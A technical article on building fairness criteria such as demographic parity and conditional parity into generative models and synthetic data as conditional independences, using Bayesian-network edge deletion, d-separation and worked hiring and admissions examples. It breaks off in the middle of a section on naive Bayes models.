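# Building fairness requirements into the structure of generative models as conditional independence

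## Generative models, sensitive attributes and conditional independence

A fairness requirement on a decision can often be stated in terms of probabilities. For example, among applicants with the same qualifications, men and women should have the same chance of an offer. Statisticians express this as a conditional independence, in which the offer is independent of sex given qualifications. A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data that can be used to produce new records. We can structure such a model so that its distribution satisfies the requirement whatever the fitted parameter values are.

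Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants and records each applicant's sex (the sensitive attribute, S), whether they held the relevant qualification (A), and whether the firm made them an offer (the outcome, Y). A generative model of these records estimates the joint distribution P(S, A, Y), which has one probability for each of the eight combinations. Sampling from the model produces artificial applicants, whose records form a synthetic table. The model can also be queried for conditional probabilities. For example, the probability that a qualified woman gets an offer is the probability of "woman, qualified, offer" divided by the probability of "woman, qualified".

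Hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies publish synthetic tables in place of real ones, usually to protect privacy. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, point out that this also lets the publisher edit the process that generates the data. An ordinary generator should match the data distribution as closely as possible, but *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) formally describes a fair generator as having a target that deliberately differs from that distribution.

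### Independence in a table of counts

Suppose the firm's records look like this.

| | Men: applicants | Men: offers | Women: applicants | Women: offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Not qualified | 40 | 4 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

S and Y are independent, written S ⊥ Y, when P(y | s) = P(y) for all values, so that learning someone's sex does not change the chance of an offer. They are not independent here, because the chance is 28% overall but 34% for men and 22% for women. S and Y are conditionally independent given A, written S ⊥ Y | A, when P(y | s, a) = P(y | a) for every combination that can occur. This condition holds here because, with or without the qualification, men and women have the same chance of an offer. The 12-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the difference in qualifications.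 The share who hold the qualification is 30 points higher among men, and holding it raises the chance of an offer by 40 points (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether the qualification is an admissible variable, meaning a legitimate ground for the difference, which cannot be determined by calculation.

### From a graph to a factorisation

The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution over these variables into one conditional per variable:

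P(s, a, y) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(y | s, a)

With two values per variable, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 free numbers, which can be chosen to give any joint distribution. A directed acyclic graph restricts the choice. Each variable is a node, arrows run between nodes without forming a loop, and the conditional for a variable can depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of these conditionals, and Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define a Bayesian network by this product form.

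Now delete the arrow from S to Y:

P(s, a, y) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(y | a)

Five numbers remain. Since P(s, a) equals P(s) · P(a | s), dividing both sides by it leaves P(y | s, a) = P(y | a), the conditional independence above. The derivation doesn't depend on the values of the five numbers, so the independence holds in the model whatever they are, even if it doesn't hold in the data. If the firm had made offers to 60% of its qualified men and 40% of its qualified women, the fitted model would give every qualified applicant the pooled rate of 53%, because it has only one offer rate for qualified applicants.

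The arrows need not represent causes. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) note in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that several graphs with different arrow directions usually fit the same distribution, and that interpreting the arrows as causal requires a further assumption.

### Reading independences off a larger graph

With more variables, one traces every path between S and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something on the path blocks it. Three patterns can occur at a node along the way:

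- In a chain, S → A → Y, sex bears on the offer only through the qualification, so anyone who knows the qualification learns nothing more from sex.
- In a fork, postcode ← S → A, the postcode hints at the qualification only because both reflect S, and the hint is worthless to anyone who knows S.
- In a collider, qualification → Y ← referral, the two causes may be unrelated among all applicants, but among those who got an offer a missing qualification makes a referral more likely.

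A chain or a fork blocks a path when its middle variable is in the conditioning set. A collider blocks the path unless the conditioning set includes the collider or one of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. Geiger and colleagues state the theorem that a d-separation implies an independence in every distribution that factorises along the graph, and that no other independence is common to all those distributions. Their algorithm finds the d-separated variables in time proportional to the number of edges.

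Colliders complicate fairness work because conditioning on one can make independent variables dependent. Suppose an interview score depends on sex (S) and ability, and ability, but not the score, affects offers (Y). Then S and Y are independent overall, but among applicants with the same score, sex gives information about ability and therefore about the offer.

The theorem also allows independences that the graph does not guarantee. In an example from Baer and colleagues, one variable influences another along two paths, with strengths 3 × (−2) and 2 × 3, and the effects cancel. Meek (2013) proved in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* that, for a given graph, the parameter settings that produce an extra independence have measure zero, so a draw from any smooth distribution over the parameters has probability zero of producing one.

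Some generators use graphs without arrows, among them, as Golob and colleagues describe, several synthesizers that protect privacy by adding noise to counts. An undirected graph stands for a joint distribution proportional to a product of non-negative functions, each over a group of mutually linked variables. For the graph S – A – Y this gives

P(s, a, y) ∝ f(s, a) · g(a, y)

For fixed a, the expression splits into a factor containing only s and a factor containing only y, so S ⊥ Y | A for any f and g. *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks* (2013) gives the general rule that a set separates two groups of variables if removing it "disconnects" them. There are no colliders, and adding variables to the set never undoes a separation.

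### Fairness criteria as independence statements

Most of the common group criteria have the form Ŷ ⊥ S | C, where Ŷ is a classifier's prediction of the outcome. They differ in what C contains.

Unlike the other criteria, fairness through unawareness restricts a decision rule, not a distribution, by forbidding the rule to take S as an input. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, show that it implies Ŷ ⊥ S given all the rule's other inputs. This guarantee is very weak if those inputs include a proxy, which is a variable that carries information about S without being admissible. Their example is car insurance in the United States, where insurers charged more in mostly minority neighbourhoods and a driver's zip code revealed a lot about their race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised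 Learning*, call such variables redundant encodings and dismiss unawareness as ineffective because of them.

Demographic parity leaves the conditioning set C empty and requires Ŷ ⊥ S, so each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. A model can't satisfy it merely by replacing S with a proxy, because the requirement applies however information about S reaches the prediction. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could satisfy it by choosing qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions, and that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome differs between groups. Ritov and colleagues still consider it appropriate for some public goods, such as places in state secondary schools, which authorities often allot by lottery.

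Conditional parity puts the admissible variables A into C, which gives Ŷ ⊥ S | A. The offers in the table above satisfy it and violate demographic parity. Ritov and colleagues recount a well-known real case, graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet departments showed a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to the competitive departments. Neither criterion implies the other. A firm that favours men among the qualified and women among the unqualified violates conditional parity, but it can still satisfy demographic parity if its overall offer rates for men and women are equal.

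Equalised odds requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute given the true outcome, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues use "equal opportunity" only for the weaker requirement of equal true positive rates, but Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) use it for equalised odds itself in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*.

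These demands can conflict. Under equalised odds, with true positive rate t and false positive rate f, each group's rate of positive prediction is

P(Ŷ = 1 | s) = f + (t − f) · P(Y = 1 | s)

so the gap between two groups is (t − f) times the gap in their true outcomes. With the firm's 34% and 22%, a predictor with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 has a gap of 8.4 points. The gap vanishes only if the groups' true outcomes are equal or if t = f, in which case the prediction is useless. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states this as a general result for demographic parity and equalised odds.

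A generator produces the outcome Y, so the criteria have to be restated for data. Vologdin and colleagues replace the prediction with the recorded outcome, assuming that the labels resemble what a reasonable classifier would output. Demographic parity then becomes S ⊥ Y, and conditional parity becomes S ⊥ Y | A. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (2026) also imposes its fairness requirement on a synthesizer as a conditional independence. Equalised odds would become Y ⊥ S | Y, which is true of any data, so it is a meaningful constraint only where a model contains a decision distinct from the true outcome. Other fairness notions are not defined as conditional independences. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists individual fairness, which needs a measure of similarity between people, and counterfactual fairness, which needs a causal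 model.

### Structure, penalty and post-hoc correction

Deleting the arrow from S to Y was a small example of structural encoding, in which the builder restricts the factorisation, the permitted connections or the ties between parameters so that the independence holds whatever values the free parameters take. The method scales up to neural networks. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) presents a generator in which each column of the table has its own small network, which reads only that column's parents in a graph. Removing a parent removes the column's direct dependence on it.

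A more common approach keeps all the connections and discourages their use. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) minimises the prediction loss plus λ times a fairness loss that grows with the dependence between the model's internal representation and S, given the admissible variables. One way to compute such a loss is to train a second network, called an adversary, to recover S from the representation while the main network learns to prevent it. This approach needs no graph, works on images and text, and lets the user tune λ.

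This kind of loss reduces dependence but does not eliminate it. In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested one on artificial images with two informative features, one of which they designated as protected. The squared distance correlation between the protected feature and the learned representation, which is zero under independence, fell from 0.432 to 0.055. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.84, slightly above the theoretical maximum of 0.83 for a classifier that does not use the protected feature.

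An adversary's failure to predict a sensitive attribute from a representation is also not good evidence that the information has gone. In Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary was right around 50% of the time at the end of training, which is about chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better in every case. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern with a simple logistic regression as the new classifier.

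In the seven-number hiring model, a penalty pushes P(y | man, a) and P(y | woman, a) together, but the model still has a separate number for each. By Meek's theorem, the parameter settings that make them exactly equal have measure zero. Optimisers don't pick settings at random, and some penalties do drive differences to exactly zero, but further training without the penalty can make the numbers differ again. This can't happen in the five-number model, which has a single number for both men and women at each value of a.

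Post-hoc correction leaves the generator unchanged and corrects the released data, a downstream classifier, or the classifier's predictions. The standard example is due to Hardt and colleagues, who take a finished yes-or-no predictor Ŷ and build a new one from Ŷ and S alone. The new predictor is defined by four probabilities, one of predicting yes for each combination of Ŷ and S. A linear programme finds the four that minimise expected loss while equalising the true and false positive rates between the two groups. The method needs no retraining, but it requires each applicant's S when the decision is made. It also corrects only one predictor, so anyone else who trains on the same synthetic table starts from uncorrected data.

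The phrase "by construction" does not always mean a structural guarantee. Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, use it for a generator that draws S as a fair coin flip and then draws the rest of the record given S. This sets the share of men and women in the table but doesn't change the offer rates within each sex, which would stay at 34% and 22% in the hiring example however many of each the generator produced. Their formula for the remaining gap is the difference between the two conditional distributions. In the classifiers they trained on the output, the ratio of the lowest group's positive rate to the highest group's averaged 0.702, where parity is 1.

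Building conditional independence into a model's structure guarantees it only in the model's distribution. A finite sample from that distribution will show small departures from independence by chance. The guarantee also does not cover the firm's recruiters, who may still treat equally qualified men and women differently, or a classifier trained on the synthetic table and applied to real applicants, among whom postcode and sex are still related. Any claim about those decisions needs a separate argument about how the model's distribution relates to the people concerned.

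## Choosing the independence requirement and finding which edges break it

Before deleting any edges, the modeler has to decide which attributes are sensitive, which variables are admissible, and on which population the result has to be fair. The choice of population affects which edges to delete. One set of deletions produces a table with equal outcome rates, and a different set produces one from which other people can train a fair classifier.

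### Sensitive attributes

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, repeat an argument that the set of sensitive attributes should include the causes of those attributes. If religion is sensitive and a person's place of origin influences their religion, then place of origin belongs in the set too. Otherwise a model builder could cut every link that starts at religion and still leave the outcome dependent on where people come from.

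Most datasets offer several candidates for S. Golob and colleagues worked with Adult, a census table whose outcome is an income above $50,000, and used three versions of S: sex alone, sex and race, and sex, race and native country. With numerical criteria, parity for sex and parity for race do not guarantee parity for the combination. For example, if a firm has equal numbers of black and white men and women among its applicants, and makes offers to all the white women, all the black men and nobody else, its offer rate is 50% for each sex and each race. Graph separation avoids this problem. If the admissible variables block every path from sex to the offer and every path from race to the offer, no open path is left from the pair, so the offer is independent of both together.

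### Broad and narrow admissible sets

Calculation can't determine which variables are admissible, so earlier work on conditional parity takes them from law or domain knowledge, as *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) cites legal scholars who want courts to choose them case by case, in keeping with the European Court of Justice's contextual approach.

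The shape of the graph doesn't determine whether an influence is acceptable either. *Supplementary Material for "DECAF"* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) compares two graphs that contain a path of the same form. In one, education affects a job offer through the résumé, and in the other, race affects a loan through the postcode. Most people would accept the influence of education, but letting postcode influence the loan is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people who live in certain areas.

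Researchers disagree about whether marital status is admissible in the Adult dataset. Van Breugel and colleagues accept occupation, weekly hours, type of employment and education as admissible, but cut the influence of marital status on income. Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2022) label marital status as admissible in the running example for *PreFair*, a method for private synthetic tables.

The argument for a broad admissible set is that some differences between groups bear directly on the decision. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hires for physically demanding jobs and counts scores on a physical test as admissible. If the admissible set were empty and scores differed between men and women, a generator of this employer's records would have to make offers unrelated to the scores. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch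 Breeze case* (2024) makes a similar point about mortgages, where requiring parity among people with the same income could make sense. A system that is allowed to use income is more useful than one that must equalise approval rates regardless of income.

One reason to keep the set of admissible variables narrow is that an admissible variable may record past discrimination, and conditioning on it then allows the resulting disparity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity also gives a decision maker "a tool to game the system". For instance, a firm that has promoted mostly men could declare management experience admissible and continue to favour men without violating the requirement.

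The number of variables to condition on also has a practical limit. According to the article on the Breeze case, groups shrink as conditions multiply, and conditional parity is best suited to cases with exactly one relevant attribute. Five admissible variables with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, few of which will contain enough men and women to compare. A generator can impose the independence in every combination, but nobody could check most of them against real decisions.

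Golob and colleagues account for the disagreement by using both a narrow and a broad set of variables in their experiments. For the Adult dataset, the narrow set contains only years of education and weekly hours, and the broad set adds type of employment, occupation and level of education. They expect a narrow set to make conditional parity behave more like demographic parity.

Wrongly admitting a variable is harder to notice than wrongly excluding one. A wrong exclusion makes classifiers trained on the table less accurate, which anyone who scores them will notice, but a wrong admission leaves a disparity in the table that a test of the stated requirement will not detect. This seems to me a good reason to start with few admitted variables and ask for an argument for each addition.

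### When conditioning on a legitimate variable creates a dependence

Some variables are legitimate grounds for a decision but still can't be used as conditioning variables. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system for repairing training data, gives the example of a college that admits applicants purely on their qualifications. Half of the men and half of the women are well qualified. Sex and qualifications both influence which of two departments applicants choose. The paper's figures, scaled to 100 applicants of each sex, are as follows.

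| | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 10 | 10 (100%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Department B | 90 | 40 (44%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Within each department, men are admitted at a higher rate than women, although nobody at the college looked at applicants' sex. The graph is sex → department ← qualification → admission, so department is a collider. Sex and qualification are independent among all applicants but not among applicants to department A, because the few men who apply there are all well qualified. Conditioning on department therefore opens a path from sex to admission.

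Salimi and colleagues compare this college with another whose departments select on hobbies that differ by sex. Its overall admission rate is 32% for both men and women, but department A admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and department B does the reverse. Conditioning on department reveals discrimination that is not visible in the overall rates. The admission rates alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of college apart. In the college that selects on qualifications, adding qualification to the conditioning set closes the path again, but only if qualifications were recorded.

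### Distributional fairness

Let P be the distribution of the real population and P′ the distribution from which the generator samples. Under van Breugel and colleagues' definition of distributional fairness, P′ is fair with respect to P if the best predictor of Y trained on P′ satisfies the chosen criterion when applied to people from P. The definition refers to the best predictor because a publisher may not trust users to care about anything except performance. If the generated table is fair in this sense, only a fair model can reach the highest performance on it.

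The definition assumes the user has a flexible model and a large synthetic table, and it gives no guarantee about a classifier trained on a few hundred rows.

If P equaled P′, the definition would require almost nothing, because a publisher could satisfy it by filling the S column with random values. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes how this could cause harm. A user finds that a model based on another column, B, predicts the outcome well and that its predictions are uncorrelated with S, so the user deploys it with confidence. But B is still related to S among real people, so the model discriminates indirectly. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) calls such tables "naively fair". For the same reason, *FairGAN* (2018), which introduced an early fair generator, tested classifiers in several ways but called only training on synthetic data and testing on real data meaningful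 in practice.

A predictor trained on a private table inherits the table's privacy. *Synthetic Data* (2022) explains that fairness doesn't carry over this way, because a predictor is fair only relative to some distribution of the features, and the real features follow a different one.

The guarantee also covers only one outcome. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that if a publisher makes a table fair for predicting loans, a user who predicts income from it has no guarantee of fairness. The paper instead disentangles S from all the other columns. This covers every future outcome, but the paper acknowledges that it may not be the best objective when the task is known.

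*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) rejects this division of labour. It judges a generator by whether its synthetic data are equally useful for each group, and recommends that anyone who wants demographic parity use a suitable learning algorithm downstream. That advice is reasonable when the publisher controls the training or can trust whoever does it, but neither is possible when the publisher releases a table to strangers.

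### Proposition 1 and the edges to delete

Finding which edges matter requires the Markov boundary of Y, the smallest set of variables whose values, once known, make all other variables irrelevant to Y. In a directed graph, it normally consists of Y's parents, Y's children, and the children's other parents. The other parents are included because each child is a collider, so once its value is known, its other parents can help predict Y.

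Write G for the graph of the real population and G′ for the generator's graph. Proposition 1 of van Breugel and colleagues can be stated like this:

*If the admissible variables A d-separate S, in G, from every variable in the Markov boundary of Y in G′, then P′ satisfies conditional parity with respect to P.*

A boundary variable in A counts as separated, but S never does, so the boundary must not contain S.

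1. The best predictor trained on P′ computes the probability of Y given all the other columns. By the definition of the Markov boundary, this equals the probability of Y given the boundary variables alone, so the prediction Ŷ is a function of those variables.
2. Now take real people with the same values of A. Any boundary variables in A are constant among them. A separates the remaining ones from S in G, so together they are independent of S.
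3. A function of variables that are jointly independent of S is independent of S. Hence Ŷ ⊥ S | A in the real population.

The word "together" in step 2 relies on the graph, because variables that are each independent of S can still jointly depend on it. For example, if S records whether two fair coin tosses match, each toss is independent of S, but the two together determine it. If S is d-separated from each of two variables, however, it is also d-separated from the pair, because any open path to the pair is an open path to one of them.

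The guarantee is structural because its proof doesn't use the values of any parameters in the generator. But the proof requires the separations in G to hold in the real population.

The edges to delete from G′ follow from the proposition:

- For unawareness, A contains every column except S and Y, so the only possible offender is S itself. The builder deletes any edge between S and Y and, for each child that they share, one of the two edges into it.
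- For conditional parity, the builder deletes the edge between Y and each boundary variable that A fails to separate from S.
- For demographic parity, A is empty, so the builder deletes the edge between Y and each boundary variable that has any open path to S.

Van Breugel and colleagues mention shared children only under unawareness, but conditional parity can also require deleting an edge into a shared child. Suppose S affects B, and B and Y both affect an admissible variable C. Then B is in Y's Markov boundary and related to S, but there is no edge between B and Y to delete, so one of the edges into C must be deleted instead.

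In the graph for the Adult dataset, unawareness removes only the edge from sex to income. Conditional parity also removes the edges to income from marital status and relationship. Demographic parity removes all of these and the edges to income from education, occupation, type of employment and weekly hours, because sex is an ancestor of all these variables.

Enlarging the admissible set can cause more edges to be deleted. This happens with the college that admits on qualifications, where the Markov boundary of admission is qualification. If nothing is admissible, sex and qualification are separated and every edge stays. If department is admissible, conditioning on it connects sex and qualification because it is a collider. The rule then deletes the edge from qualification to admission, so admission is random in the synthetic table. If both department and qualification are admissible, every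 edge stays.

A distribution is faithful to its graph if it has no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. Van Breugel and colleagues state that if P and P′ are both faithful, the listed deletions are necessary as well as sufficient for fairness. Without faithfulness, the deletions still guarantee fairness, but exact cancellations may make some of them unnecessary.

### Cutting the wrong edge in a three-variable chain

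Consider the chain S → B → Y, where B is a proxy, with these probabilities:

- P(B=1 | S=1) = 0.8 and P(B=1 | S=0) = 0.4
- P(Y=1 | B=1) = 0.7 and P(Y=1 | B=0) = 0.2

The rates of positive outcomes in the real population are

P(Y=1 | S=1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

P(Y=1 | S=0) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the publisher wants demographic parity. Cutting S → B seems natural because sensitive information enters there. The generator then draws B from its overall distribution, with P(B=1) = 0.6. The rate of positive outcomes is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 for both groups, so the table, judged by itself, has perfect parity. In this chain, filling the S column with random values would give the same table.

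A downstream classifier trained on the table learns to score people 0.7 when B=1 and 0.2 when B=0, because the cut didn't change how the outcome depends on B. For real people, B still depends on S, so the scores average 0.60 in one group and 0.40 in the other, just as they would have without the cut. At a decision threshold of 0.5, everyone with B=1 gets a positive prediction, which is 80% of one group and 40% of the other. This parity gap of 40 percentage points is twice the gap in the original outcomes.

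Proposition 1 explains the failure. The Markov boundary of Y in the generator is still B, and nothing in the real graph separates B from S.

Cutting B → Y instead empties the boundary. The generator draws Y with probability 0.5 whatever the value of B, so a well-trained classifier gives everyone a score of 0.5 and the gap is zero on any population. But B no longer helps to predict Y. Someone who knew the true relation could guess Y correctly for 74% of real people (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8), while a user of this table can do no better than 50%. *Synthetic Data* calls this approach extreme because it removes the contaminated feature altogether, not just the influence of S on it. Cutting S → B is milder, but it fails because nobody can make the same cut in the real population.

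If B were admissible, conditional parity would hold without deleting any edges, since B separates S from Y. Van Breugel and colleagues note that their definitions classify a distribution as either fair or unfair, whereas the 80% rule in US discrimination law tolerates some disparity. The real rates in the chain, 0.40 and 0.60, have a ratio of 67%, which would fail that rule. Deleting edges in the chain either removes the disparity entirely or leaves it unchanged, so it cannot raise the ratio to just 80%.

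### Blocking only directed paths

A milder rule, based on a causal definition of fairness, restricts only directed paths from S to Y, along which every arrow points towards Y. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which in the graph means deleting the arrows into it. Salimi and colleagues call a decision procedure justifiably fair if, after an intervention that fixes all the admissible variables, and possibly others, intervening on S does not change the distribution of the outcome. They prove that a procedure is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to the outcome passes through an admissible variable. The converse also holds if the distribution is faithful to the causal graph.

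Fixing an admissible variable breaks every directed path through it. Paths that enter S through an incoming arrow don't count, because the intervention on S deletes that arrow.

For a generator, van Breugel and colleagues apply this by deleting the last edge into Y on each directed path from S that avoids the admissible variables. Criteria based on directed paths generally need fewer deletions than those based on d-separation, but the same name can refer to either kind. Golob and colleagues define their cuts for demographic parity and conditional parity by directed paths, while the edge sets listed above use d-separation.

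What the milder rule permits is correlation without causation. Suppose place of origin influences both religion and schooling, and schooling influences offers:

religion ← place of origin → schooling → offer

When S is religion, no directed path leads from S to the offer, so the rule deletes no edges, even though offer rates may differ greatly between religions. Under d-separation, demographic parity requires deleting the edge from schooling to the offer. Adding place of origin to the sensitive attributes, as Zuo and colleagues recommend, removes much of this disagreement, because a directed path leads from place of origin to the offer. If S has no causes in the graph and the admissible set is empty, the rules differ only over columns that Y influences, such as salary after hiring. A classifier would rarely have those columns at the time of the decision.

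Cases with colliders favour the directed-path rule. In the college that admits on qualifications, no directed path leads from sex to admission, so the rule leaves the graph unchanged even when department is declared admissible, which matches most people's judgement of the case. But the rule permits gaps that show up in any comparison of rates, and it depends on the directions of the arrows, which are often the least certain part of the graph. A publisher who has to answer for measured disparities should therefore use d-separation. The directed-path rule keeps more of the data's usefulness, and a publisher can use it if they have to answer for the effects of S and have good grounds for the directions of the arrows.

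### Why equalised odds resists edge deletion

Equalised odds requires Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, where Ŷ is the prediction of a classifier trained later. Ŷ is not a column of the table or a node in the generator's graph, so removing an edge from the graph can't express the requirement directly. Van Breugel and colleagues conclude that DECAF can't be used for equalised odds.

The chain illustrates the problem. A user who trains on faithful synthetic data and predicts a positive outcome whenever B=1 gets these error rates on real people:

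| | S=1 | S=0 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.56 / 0.60 = 93% | 0.28 / 0.40 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.24 / 0.40 = 60% | 0.12 / 0.60 = 20% |

Equalised odds fails badly, but it would hold trivially if another user took the same table and scores and set the threshold at 0.8, because every prediction would be negative and all four rates would be zero. The publisher controls the table but not the threshold. Under Proposition 1, demographic parity holds at every threshold, because thresholding scores that are independent of S gives decisions that are independent of S.

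Deleting B → Y would also produce equalised odds, but only by making every score the same. The case is more favourable when the real graph is S → Y → B, as when sex affects the risk of a disease and a blood test reflects only the disease. If the generator omits the edge from S to Y, the best predictor uses the test alone. Equalised odds then holds because, among real people with the same disease status, the test result is independent of sex. That independence comes from how the test works in reality, and the publisher can't create it by editing the generator.

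### When the real graph is uncertain

The builder knows the generator's graph exactly because they built it, but they may be wrong about G, the graph of the real population. Proposition 1 uses G only to establish that A separates S from certain variables, so an error in G matters only if it changes whether one of those separations holds.

An extra edge in the assumed graph does not harm fairness. Adding an edge can open paths but never close one, so at worst the builder deletes more edges than necessary and the data become less useful.

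The guarantee can fail if the graph is missing an edge. If the builder of the three-variable chain overlooks the link between S and B, then B appears unrelated to S, the edge from B to Y stays, and the scores still average 0.60 and 0.40. An unrecorded common cause of S and B creates the same problem. With enough data, a simple independence test between S and B would reveal either mistake.

Reversing an arrow can change which edges the directed-path rule deletes, but often doesn't change which ones the d-separation rule deletes. The chain S → B → Y and the fork S ← B → Y fit the same data equally well. For demographic parity, the d-separation rule deletes B → Y in both. The directed-path rule deletes it in the chain but deletes nothing in the fork, so a builder who wrongly draws the fork leaves the whole disparity in place. Reversals like this one, which preserve all the independences, don't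 harm the generator's fit. Van Breugel and colleagues show that, under ideal training conditions, their generator converges to the data distribution with any graph whose separations all hold in the data.

They also tested wrong graphs on a credit approval dataset into which they had injected direct discrimination by ethnicity. They removed, added or reversed random edges, with ten runs for each kind of change. Removing edges lowered the quality of the synthetic data, while adding or reversing them did not, and they report that debiasing remained consistent throughout. However, they allowed no added edge that would create a new indirect path from ethnicity to approval, so the test provides little evidence about indirect discrimination that a builder has overlooked.

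A cautious builder can avoid relying on G. If every variable in the Markov boundary of Y is admissible, the best predictor is a function of A alone, and conditional parity holds on any population. Salimi and colleagues prove a corresponding result for justifiable fairness. In their version for training data, the label only has to be independent of the inadmissible variables given A, which the builder can test without a graph. This version assumes a "reasonable classifier", one whose predictions approximate the label probabilities in its training data. *CausalPre* (2025) builds on this work to repair data without constructing an explicit graph. The drawback is that the builder also has to remove inadmissible variables unrelated to S, and Salimi and colleagues warn that dropping even one inadmissible variable can hurt accuracy.

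Other researchers try to learn as much of the graph as the data allow. In general, the data identify only a class of graphs with the same independences, which researchers draw as one graph with some undirected edges. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that algorithms for learning the graph need to be supplemented with expert knowledge, and that experts may disagree.

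Zuo and colleagues use such partly directed graphs to achieve counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction for a person would have been the same had that person's S been different. A predictor meets this requirement if it uses only variables that are not descendants of S. Their algorithm sorts variables into definite descendants, which descend from S in every graph in the class, definite non-descendants, which do so in none, and possible descendants, which do so in some but not all.

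Zuo and colleagues used simulations to measure how much incomplete knowledge of the graph increases prediction error. Across 100 random graphs with ten variables each, a model that used every column had an average error of 0.62, and its predictions shifted by 0.29 on average when S changed. A model restricted to the true non-descendants of S had an error of 1.07 and no shift. Using only the definite non-descendants raised the error to 1.14. Adding the possible descendants lowered it to 1.03 but produced an average shift of 0.02. Most of the increase in error thus came from the fairness requirement. Not knowing the full graph added 0.07, though this grew to 0.18 with thirty variables. These figures are a best case, because the simulations derived each partly directed graph from the true one instead of estimating it from data.

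They also found that one piece of background knowledge removes the ambiguity. If S has no causes in the graph, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant, and the builder can proceed as if the full graph were known. This assumption is plausible for sex, which education and salary can't cause. In a dataset on 395 students' mathematics grades, the method identified study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking as the descendants of sex. Leaving out sex and these descendants raised the prediction error only from 3.49 to 3.51. The result holds only if the data have no unrecorded common causes and no selection bias.

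With many variables, even the partly directed graph is hard to estimate, because the algorithm needs many independence tests and their errors accumulate. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters, for example all the medical results, and learning a graph over the clusters. The method lists the sets of clusters that might be the right ones to adjust for when estimating the effect of S, then trains a classifier with a penalty on the worst unfairness found across those sets. The user doesn't need to know the structure inside each cluster. But the penalty does not guarantee fairness by construction, and the theory still assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones.

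## Tying the parameters of a probabilistic circuit

Deleting edges controls which columns can influence the outcome, but if the recorded outcome is a past decision, such as a job offer, it may already contain the discrimination that the builder wants to remove. The builder can instead keep every column and add a hidden variable for the decision each person would have received without bias. This variable has to be independent of S, while the recorded outcome can depend on S as strongly as it does in the data.

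### Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes models

Naive Bayes classifies with a simple generative model in which the features are independent given the label. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) proposed three ways to make its predictions independent of S. The first changes the probability of a positive decision. The second trains a separate model for each value of S and balances them. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased label.

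Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, give the factorisation of the second model:

P(s, x, y) = P(s) · P(y | s) · ∏ P(xₖ | y, s)

The product runs over the features. Nothing in the model makes Y independent of S, so an algorithm adjusts the counts of Y and S after training. In the hiring example, it would start with 34 offers to men and 22 to women. If the model predicts fewer offers than the data contain, the algorithm moves 0.66 from the count of women without an offer to the count of women with one. This amount is 0.01 times the number of men without an offer. Otherwise, it moves 0.22, or 0.01 times the number of women with an offer, from the count of men with an offer to the count of men without one. It repeats this until the gap in predicted offers disappears. Refitting the model to the original counts would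 bring the gap back.

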